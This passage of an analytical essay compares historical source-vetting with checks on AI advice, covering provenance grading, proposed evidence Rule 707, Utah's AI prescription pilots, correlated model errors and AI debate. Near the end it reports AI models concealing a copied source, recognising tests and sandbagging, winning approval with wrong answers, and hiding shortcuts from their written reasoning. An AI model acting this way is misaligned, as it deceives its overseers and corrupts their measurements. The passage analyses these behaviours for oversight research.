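| Rejected transmitter | Reject it and quarantine the transmitter | The same | The same |

A person reviews contradictions because they don't always mean that something is wrong. In Raja's example, one textbook gives the momentum of a photon, a particle of light, as Planck's constant divided by its wavelength. An existing page defines momentum as mass times velocity, which would give a photon no momentum. Both formulas are correct within their own areas of physics, so the reviewer notes on each page where its formula applies. When Raja ran an earlier version on physics textbooks, it found 19 contradictions, all of this kind. Automatically rejecting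 whatever contradicted the existing pages would have excluded correct results from quantum mechanics.

### Twenty thousand statements about physics

Raja tested the grading on 20,000 statements from two sets of physics textbooks. A program assigned each statement at random to a scraper and a writing model, then planted faults such as swapped digits, reversed signs and missing negatives at a rate fixed for each transmitter. The system used 30% of the statements to grade the transmitters and the remaining 14,001 to test those grades. It did this for five subjects in each of ten runs, so each transmitter could receive up to 50 grades.

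| Transmitter | Planted fault rate | Grades earned |
|---|---|---|
| Current scraper | 1% | Reliable in all 50 cases |
| Better writing model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 |
| Worse writing model | 15% | Rejected in 49, weak in one |
| Old scraper | 18% | None |

The system graded three of the four transmitters correctly but missed the worst, the old scraper. Raja says it had handled too few statements on any one subject to earn a grade. Grading by subject does carry that risk, but the explanation is odd here. By Raja's own account, each scraper was equally likely to handle any given statement, and the old one was among the largest sources of faults, so it can hardly have handled only a few statements. Something else in the grading procedure may have been responsible.

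Hadith critics distrusted reports from people they could not grade, but in Raja's table an ungraded transmitter counts like one with a middling grade. As a result, the worst program in the experiment, which had no grade, was treated better than a program with a weak grade.

The system also quarantined 4,057 statements, 29% of those it was tested on, because the worse writing model had handled them. Raja could trace each decision to that model's grade. But the model had damaged only 15% of what it handled, so most of the quarantined statements were probably correct. Ibn Mahdi had defended keeping imperfect transmitters to avoid this kind of loss.

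Raja had planned to compare the errors of Raja's system with those of a simpler one that relied on a confidence score, with both releasing the same share of statements to users, at shares from 20% to 90%. But Raja's system never released more than 4.8%, so no fair comparison was possible.

None of the statements Raja's system released contained a planted fault, while about 16% of the simpler system's did. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the simpler system relied on confidence scores that were unrelated to whether a statement was damaged, so it was choosing more or less at random. Raja's system also had help from a simulated human reviewer who never made a mistake.

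Raja blames the low share on the content checker, which compared words instead of meanings and could not judge most ordinary prose. The table therefore sent most statements with middling chains to the reviewer, who could handle only a limited number. In a separate trial, less strict grading raised the share to 10%, but the system recovered at most one of the four grades. Auditing more statements made the results worse, because the grading rule penalized good transmitters too heavily for occasional mistakes.

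Corroboration worked more often, and perhaps too often. Raja's program matched sentences from the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and upgraded the claim in all 603 pairs it evaluated. It correctly refused an upgrade in eight cases designed to test for refusal. But only 65% of a sample of the matched pairs clearly stated the same fact. Simple English editors also often rewrite the English article, so the two editions may amount to one source.

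Engineers can use records like these to find where a fault entered, and a grade can warn users about a program whose work someone has already checked, but neither can establish that a new claim is true. That takes a much better content checker, and users with one good enough to judge most claims would have less need of the isnad. The grades also came from comparing the programs' output with text that Raja knew to be undamaged, so the registry would have little basis for grading programs on questions where nobody has the right answers.

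### Grading reports and transmitters together

Raja's system grades the transmitters first and then uses the grades to judge claims. *Crowdsourced Information Authentication* (Ghriss, 2025), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an algorithm that does both together. It scores each report based on its transmitters and each transmitter based on the reports, and repeats this until the scores settle. It also uses the weakest-link rule, and it gives a second chain less credit the more links it shares with the first.

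In Ghriss's invented example, Ali starts with a score of 0.9, Bob with 0.6 and Carol with 0.5. Bob and Carol both pass on a doubtful saying from Ali, and Carol also attributes a false one to him. Ali and Bob each end up at 0.21 and Carol at 0.10. With different settings, Bob's score rises to 0.81 after one round, so the numbers mean little by themselves, although Carol comes last either way.

Ali loses credibility because of a saying that Carol may have made up. Ibn Hibban would first have asked whether any of Ali's other students had heard it from him.

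### When an expert relies on AI

Courts also want to know how an AI result was produced. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember his prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. When the court asked Copilot the same question more than once, it got a different figure each time. The court found the expert's calculations untrustworthy. In Raja's system, the forgotten prompt would count as a gap in the chain.

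In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a federal court in Delaware excluded a patent expert's testimony partly because he could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the patents' importance. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, discussed both cases. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, takes them as evidence that judges can already handle an expert's reliance on AI by applying Rule 702, which covers expert testimony, or a similar standard.

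### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. For example, a party might call someone who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) sets out the version that the committee published for comment in August 2025. The rule covers "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence coming from a witness. A court may admit such evidence only if it meets Rule 702's requirements. The output of "simple scientific instruments" is exempt.

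The comment period ended in February 2026. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) lists three written comments that supported the rule without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the wording would encourage unreliable evidence. Others worried that lawyers would see the rule as a way to present AI evidence without an expert.

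Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the current law, but a new rule might still draw lawyers' attention to an option few had used.

The Justice Department wanted no rule, because it thought the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said defenders were already seeing AI evidence. She distinguished software that only copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that looks for patterns in them or infers relationships. The second kind of tool is used for an analyst's work, and an analyst's testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702.

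Another objection, quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 hearing schedule and testimony packet* (2026), is that judges would have to translate language about human experts into terms that fit machines. The critic wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines. Capra answers that the same output would then face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. This is persuasive because adding a witness does not make a program more accurate.

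The committee worried that nobody can cross-examine a program. Its draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. But cross-examination of human experts has a mixed record, and an opponent can partly make up for its absence by giving a program hundreds of questions with known answers, or by repeating the disputed question, as the court did in *Weber*. This requires access to the same version of the program and a record of what the original user typed. Judges would consider both under the draft note.

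The note also advises judges to exclude most results that nobody can explain, unless testing has shown that the system has a low error rate. That exception is sensible because a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong result. Black-box studies of fingerprint examiners work on the same principle. The tests still have to resemble the case in court.

#### From comment to delay

On 7 May 2026 the committee considered several rewritten versions. Members preferred one that replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for instruments and requires notice to the other side. Under this version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as validation tests, could be enough.

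The committee did not publish this version for comment. It wanted to hear from technical experts and lawyers first, so Furman's report for the parent committee's June meeting recommended no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) listed the meeting with experts for 15 October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Ontario was moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the text of the province's rules was due that month.

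Rule 707 deals with whether an AI result is reliable. The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for deepfakes, where the question is whether a recording is authentic. Someone who challenges a recording would first have to produce evidence that AI fabricated it, and the other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee is unsure whether courts need the rule yet. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge.

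### Bellin's alternative

Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person said outside court in order to prove that it is true. This rule against hearsay covers only statements by people, so a witness can repeat an AI system's output. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Some AI statements would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is.

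Bellin writes that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment. That was premature, since the committee was still studying a revised version, but Law360's report suggests he may turn out to be right.

The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a program. This objection is weak. Courts apply the hearsay rule to statements by people who have died, and nobody can cross-examine them either.

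A more serious difficulty is that many exceptions to the rule depend on human psychology. For example, a court may admit what someone shouted in the shock of an accident, because the speaker had little time to invent a lie. That reasoning does not apply to a chatbot. Judges would probably have to use a broader exception for trustworthy statements, and they would need the same error rates that Rule 707 calls for to apply it.

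### A police officer and a chatbot

Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. The officer might, for instance, have typed in the case file and asked who was guilty. Bellin says no current rule of evidence squarely prevents such testimony.

The chatbot's testimony would almost certainly fail under Rule 707. The judge would first ask whether Rule 702 would apply if a human witness had offered the same conclusion. If so, the prosecution would have to show that the chatbot reliably identifies culprits from files like this one. That would require tests on cases where the culprit is known for certain, and a conviction alone does not establish that. The revised version of the rule would ordinarily require an expert as well.

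But suppose the officer had only asked the chatbot whether a man in a video was limping. A witness would not need to be an expert to answer that, so Rule 702 would not apply, and neither would Rule 707. The jury might then hear the chatbot's answer without any test of its accuracy.

Bellin's rule would cover both answers. The officer would be repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that it was true, so unless an exception applied, the judge could exclude it without learning how chatbots work. The officer could probably still mention the chatbot to explain why the police searched a particular house, because that explanation does not depend on the chatbot being right.

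For this officer, Bellin's rule is simpler and leaves fewer gaps. Rule 707 suits a facial recognition program that researchers have tested on thousands of photographs better, because the court most needs to know how often the program is wrong on pictures like the one in the case. Lawmakers could combine the two by treating AI statements as hearsay and adding an exception for systems with a low error rate in similar conditions. Courts would then exclude the output of the officer's chatbot unless someone had tested it on that kind of question.

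## Track records, agreement and debate as checks on AI advice

A court can ask how often a chatbot is wrong, but people can measure its error rate only on questions whose answers they already know. They also want AI to help with questions that nobody can answer yet. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks whose results they cannot judge unaided.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, compares the problem with the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody could verify when they started, so he asks which of their methods might also work for training AI. He lists four:

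- They try out ideas and see which ones work, which is an outcome test.
- They review each other's work.
- They work on a problem in good faith for years and share what they find.
- They bet on their beliefs in markets, where an investor can reward a good idea before anyone has proved it.

Hubinger is sceptical of peer review, because whole disciplines have learned to produce interesting results that don't hold up. He groups debate between AI models with peer review. One critic replied that outcome tests and markets are little use in philosophy, so philosophy has to rely on good faith, which nobody can yet take for granted in an AI system. Another suggested that testing even a few claims might make the other methods more reliable, because models that had agreed on something false would sometimes get caught. That is still a guess, but it is a good reason to begin with track records.

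### Trust in stages

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that people should base their trust in AI partly on its demonstrated competence. Utah is trying this with medicine in a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a list of preapproved topical treatments.

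The pilot has three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of them:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
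| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the system must agree with the physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

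Like the theologians at Poitiers, Utah allows something to be used without certifying its source. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements with companies do not endorse their technology.

#### What 100 good prescriptions rule out

Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. If the system errs on each patient independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n patients without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run of 100 at least one time in twenty is the solution of

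(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 0.03.

A clean run of 100 therefore rules out error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower. Rare harms are harder to exclude, as the last column shows for a side effect in one patient in 2,000.

| Patients without an error | Error rate ruled out | Chance of missing a 1-in-2,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 95% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 78% |
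| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 22% |

The system can meet the pilot's 95% target even if the physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, although its true rate of disagreement could then plausibly be as high as 10%. Some of those disagreements may be matters of taste or mistakes by the physician.

Agreement can also make the system look better than it is, because the physicians are approving a prescription that the system has already written. A fingerprint examiner who knows a colleague's conclusion tends to reach it too. The state could reduce this problem by having the physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

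A remaining error rate of 3% may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be much too high for a drug that can stop someone's heart. Success with acne would also be poor evidence of reliability on such a drug. Croesus made a similar mistake when he tested his oracles on one kind of question and relied on them for another.

The same mistake is possible within a single subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 open-ended questions. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on the written answers. The multiple-choice test ranked the models in almost the right order, so it would help someone choose between them, but it would be very misleading about how far to rely on the best one. Models whose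 written answers were more relevant to the question tended to be less correct.

#### Patience and vigilance

Earning trust this way is slow. An earlier Utah pilot lets a system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, but physicians must approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and the office thought it too early for firm conclusions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September.

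In the acne pilot's third stage, a physician reviews only a small share of the prescriptions. If the system writes 200 in a month, the physician checks 20. If an update made 2% of the prescriptions wrong, the physician would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a bad one that month, unless a patient reported a side effect. Even this limited review is safer than Maimonides' rule that people should stop testing a prophet who has proved himself.

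### Right once and right every time

A track record also depends on what the examiner counts as success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Given several tries, they solved every family at least once, so they were able to answer but did not do so reliably.

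These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because each family began with a question that at least one model had already got wrong. But even a small error rate matters to someone who relies on many answers. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time has a 54% chance of answering twenty questions without a mistake.

Users can check an AI's answer by asking the same question again in different words, since at least one answer must be wrong if the two conflict. A court used this check when it asked Copilot to repeat an expert's calculation. Matching answers can still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake every time. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving a model more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

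### When different models agree

An obvious next step is to ask a model from another company. This second opinion adds less if the two models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of test results. In Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. In the other collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

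Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on their errors only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 with a different measure, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

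Some of this similarity may come from errors in the answer key. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues re-examined a sample of the questions used on Helm and estimated that about 6% contained errors. Where the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and researchers will record a shared mistake. This would affect the best models most. It probably can't explain the whole pattern, since Kim and colleagues also found similar errors when they compared models' ratings of job applicants with their own ratings.

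A majority vote among several models can't correct a mistake that most of them share. It also gives weak models' answers the same weight as strong models' answers.

#### What a second opinion is worth

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models missed. It doesn't measure how often they miss the same questions, which matters just as much. Suppose each of two models is right 90% of the time on four-option questions.

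Suppose two AI models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, about 0.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If instead each model is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong, and their answers match in 60% of those shared errors, they will both be right on 85% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%. About 3.4% of the answers they agree on will then be wrong.

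That is eight times worse than independence would suggest, but still much better than the 10% error rate of one model alone, so it is worth asking a second model. A tenth model adds much less, for the same reason that more witnesses add little when they may share a source. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because it proves that at least one model is wrong and shows the user where to focus their checking.

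Developers often have one model grade another to avoid paying people to do it, and shared errors are a bigger problem there. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges gave inflated scores to models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges also scored stronger models too low, because they failed to recognise right answers that they would have missed themselves. Someone has to check a judge's marks against known answers before anyone relies on them.

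### Family trees of models

An editor who finds the same mistakes in two manuscripts suspects that they have a common ancestor, and the same reasoning can show which AI advisers are related. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, but an editor would treat two manuscripts with this many shared mistakes as one source.

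PhyloLM, which Nicolas Yax and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds family trees of models with methods from genetics. It gives every model the same set of unfinished texts and has each one continue every text many times. It treats a text as a gene and the different continuations as variants of that gene. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of text g that begin with a, and P₂(a|g) is the same for the second model, their similarity is

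S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where each sum runs over all the texts and continuations. The distance between the models is −ln S.

Suppose there is one text and two possible continuations. Two models that both choose the first continuation 80% of the time have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0. If one chooses it 80% of the time and the other 20%, their similarity is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, and their distance is about 0.75. A program then joins the closest models into a tree. Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the trees captured the known relationships fairly well.

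Maas would have objected to PhyloLM counting every shared continuation, because he thought only shared mistakes show descent. But an unfinished text usually has many acceptable continuations, so repeatedly choosing the same ones is still informative. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) groups models by their wrong answers, which is closer to the editors' method.

Both methods have the same problem that editors had with copyists who worked from two manuscripts. Developers sometimes train a system on the output of several others, and a tree that gives each system only one parent can't show this. Two unrelated systems may also share mistakes because they learned from the same web pages. The source of shared mistakes hardly matters to a user choosing a second adviser, since they make the second opinion less valuable either way.

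### Two models before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI models debate a question before a judge who knows less than either of them. The models defend opposite answers and take turns criticising each other, and the judge decides who won. In training, the models would earn a reward for winning.

Suppose one model tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, and the other says that the first medicine slows the breakdown of the second. When the first model denies this, the other quotes the sentence in the drug's leaflet that gives the warning. The patient can't assess the chemistry but can read that sentence. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of the story while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The opponent also knows as much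 as the model it is challenging, unlike most lawyers cross-examining a witness.

#### The experiments of 2024

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about long stories. The debating models had read the story, but the judges had not. Each debater defended one of two answers, only one of which was right. Debaters could quote passages, and a program checked the quotes against the story.

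| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, presumably because skill helped the debater arguing for the truth more than their opponent. A single persuasive adviser has no opponent to correct it, which is worrying if training rewards persuasion.

The improvement is large, but the judges started without the story, so much of the benefit could have come from the quotations. A judge with time to read the story would not have needed them. The experiment is better evidence that debate can supply missing facts than that it can help judges follow reasoning beyond their ability.

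Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated that difference later in 2024. They used weaker language models as judges and added questions on mathematics, coding, logic and images. They compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, and with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But it consistently beat the judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

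The random assignment also makes consultancy a weak comparison for debate, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much worse than most chatbots. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the models chose their own side. In that version too, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

#### Judges with strong opinions

Real judges often have opinions before the debate starts. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid-19 and climate change. The participants judged factual claims after talking to either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides.

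Debate made people 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did, depending on the topic. On Covid-19 claims, the gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 for sceptics, who most needed correcting. The human judges were right about 70% of the time overall, which is low for questions with established answers.

The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters may matter more in future. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed as the supervised system became stronger than its overseer. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed about 52% of the time at a 400-point gap, and less often against stronger systems. These estimates are a rough guide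 to the trend because they come from a simple game and a model fitted to it.

#### When debate fails

A debater can hide an error in an argument so long that the opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. The judge sees a detailed argument from one side, while the other can only say that it doesn't believe the argument. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one model breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. But the proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates, and many long arguments, including most mathematical proofs, may not meet that condition.

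The debaters' confidence doesn't help either. In 2025, Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen had language models debate each other and asked each to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% at the start to 83% by the final round, although only one side could win.

The experiments are also set up so that somebody always argues for the right answer. Outside the laboratory, two models may give a user the same wrong answer, leaving nothing to debate. The user can tell one of them to disagree, but it may not produce the correct answer. Debate therefore depends on the models making different errors, just as voting does.

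A judge who is right 88% of the time after a debate would do better to accept the answers of a model known to be right 95% of the time. When a model has a good track record on the same kind of question, and no reason to mislead, adding a debate can make the user's decisions worse. Debate is more useful when nobody has measured the model's accuracy and the dispute depends on something the user can check, as when the patient reads the warning in the leaflet.

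## Where the comparison with AI fails

A patient who lets two models argue and then reads the leaflet is treating them much as a jury treats opposing experts. The case for doing this is an argument from analogy. Hadith critics, examiners of prophets, editors and judges learned something about vetting sources they could not check. If AI advice is like those sources, their methods should work on it too. The likeness has to hold in six respects:

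1. An AI system's answer is testimony.
2. The answer is a report that the system passes on from somewhere else.
3. The source has a stable character, so its past is a guide to its future.
4. The tests did not shape the source.
5. People can examine the reasons the source gives.
6. The source has something to lose if it is wrong.

No single method needs all six premises. An editor comparing manuscripts relies on the second, whether or not the copyists had reputations to lose, while a court that puts a witness under oath relies heavily on the sixth. A premise that is false of AI therefore rules out some methods but not others.

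### Can a program give its word?

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than that person to find out the truth about a subject and can help them do so. Goldman holds that an authority must also have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements. Others require only that it be better placed and reliable. Lange (2025) takes the second view in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arguing that because some AI systems already plainly do the work of authorities, it must be a mistake to require beliefs. Someone who agrees with Goldman can reply that a system can do some of an authority's work without being one, just as a calculator does some of an accountant's work without being an accountant.

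Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people in practice treat chatbots' answers as testimony. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but they don't argue with it or wonder whether it is sincere. They do argue with chatbots, accept corrections from them and get annoyed when the answers are evasive. One might object that people are only playing along with a machine designed to apologise. Petruzella replies that anyone who forms beliefs and acts on a system's answers has already given it standing as a source. That is true, but people also act on thermometer readings, so acting on an answer does not by itself show that someone treats it as testimony.

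This dispute matters little to someone wondering whether to take two medicines together. A known-answer test works on a thermometer, which has no beliefs, so it could also work on an AI system that has none. If the system is only an instrument, the user can't ask whether it is honest. But someone could still have rigged it, so the user would have to ask who built it and what they wanted from it.

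Philosophers also disagree about how far to defer to an authority. Linda Zagzebski and others hold that its verdict should replace one's own reasons, because mixing in a weaker judgement is likely to make the result less accurate. Lange thinks one should add the verdict to one's own reasons. Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions of some kind, a user is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the system is right are

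(0.95 × 0.30) to (0.05 × 0.70), or about 8 to 1.

Under both views, the user should follow the system's advice. The user would be 95% confident in it under the first view and 89% under the second, a difference that could matter if the treatment is dangerous.

The two views lead to different actions when the user knows something the system doesn't. Lange would have people defer by default, except in four cases: when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the user has evidence the system probably did not consider. A patient can easily recognize the last case, for example if she never mentioned a herbal remedy she takes. Recognizing the first two depends on tests that someone else must run and publish. In the third, she again has to choose between two authorities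 who disagree.

### Answers that nobody passed on

A hadith critic asked whether the Prophet had really said something, but much AI advice is new, so there is no original statement to verify. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys takes three medicines, and no leaflet covers that combination. The system reads the three leaflets and a guideline on kidney disease, then works out a dose. A perfect source record would list those documents and the version of the model. Even if every document were genuine and correct, the dose could still be wrong because the system made a mistake in the reasoning that combined them.

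Recording the reasoning as well may not be enough. *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026) describes a worst case in which the record is complete and every step looks sensible, but nobody can understand the result.

But courts have long dealt with new opinions. John Smeaton formed his own opinion about why the harbour at Wells was silting up. Judges screen such opinions by examining the expert's method, and one can do the same with the dose. So the second premise fails for a lot of AI advice, but this mainly means that judges are a better model than hadith critics for assessing it.

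Some answers that look new also have a source. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a method for training language models. The goal was to match the results of SDPO, a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score. It had built its method on a partial copy of SDPO and never mentioned the name, although it had searched the starting code for it. The record of the agent's actions revealed a source that its write-up left out, an omission that a hadith critic would have recognised as tadlis.

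### A source that keeps changing

Al-Bukhari could compare a transmitter's reports from several decades, but a company can replace an AI model overnight, so Raja's registry starts a new record for each version. The same version can also answer differently when someone rewords the question. Lange notes that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on the order of the options, whereas a careful person would choose the same answer regardless of the order.

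A bad track record can go out of date as quickly as a good one, because models can improve. In December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

People change too, and in one way a model is much steadier than a person. If the developer keeps a copy of a version, a tester can put the same question to it next year under the same conditions, and the model will not have changed or retained anything from the first test. The premise that an adviser stays the same can therefore hold for one version with fixed instructions and settings. But the public often knows a system only by its brand name, which may cover many versions.

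### Trained by the people who judge it

Forgers learned what hadith critics wanted and supplied it, so the tests affected the older sources too. But a forger had to guess what would convince a critic, whereas developers often train a model by repeatedly adjusting it towards answers that people approve of. If those people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the training rewards whatever convinces them.

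In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win people's approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at winning approval but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. Some of the trained models' answers used invented or selective evidence, and some of their programs passed the reviewers' simple tests but failed on other inputs.

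If training an AI leads reviewers to approve more of its wrong answers, their approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, their approval doubles the odds that an answer is right. If training raises the share of wrong answers they approve to 65%, their approval multiplies those odds by only about 1.2.

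The models in that experiment are old, and the reviewers were in a hurry. Developers can also reward answers that pass a direct check instead of answers that please a reader. This works for programs, which can be run, and for proofs, but not for most medical or legal advice, where a check may take years. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. This could help developers remove the cause of a bad habit, whereas penalizing the habit might only teach a model to hide it.

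Petruzella points out a related problem with models' reports about their own inner states. A model's denial that it is conscious is suspect if developers trained it to give that answer, and the same is true of a claim to be conscious or an expression of doubt. Statements of confidence are easier to check, because a tester can count how many of the answers a model rated 90% certain were right.

Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this and on deliberate underperformance. If a model errs in a share e of real cases, recognises a share r of its tests and makes no errors in those, its measured error rate will be

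(1 − r)e.

A model that errs in 4% of real cases would appear to err in only 2% if it recognised half its tests and answered all of those correctly. To reduce this problem with human examiners, the Houston laboratory hid tests among their ordinary cases. Developers can similarly build tests from real requests, or check a random sample of the answers users received.

### The reasons a model writes down

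The reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer may not be what produced the answer, so it may be less of an improvement on an oracle than it looks. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions and measured how often models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

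Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any released model.

| What Google measured | Result |
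|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

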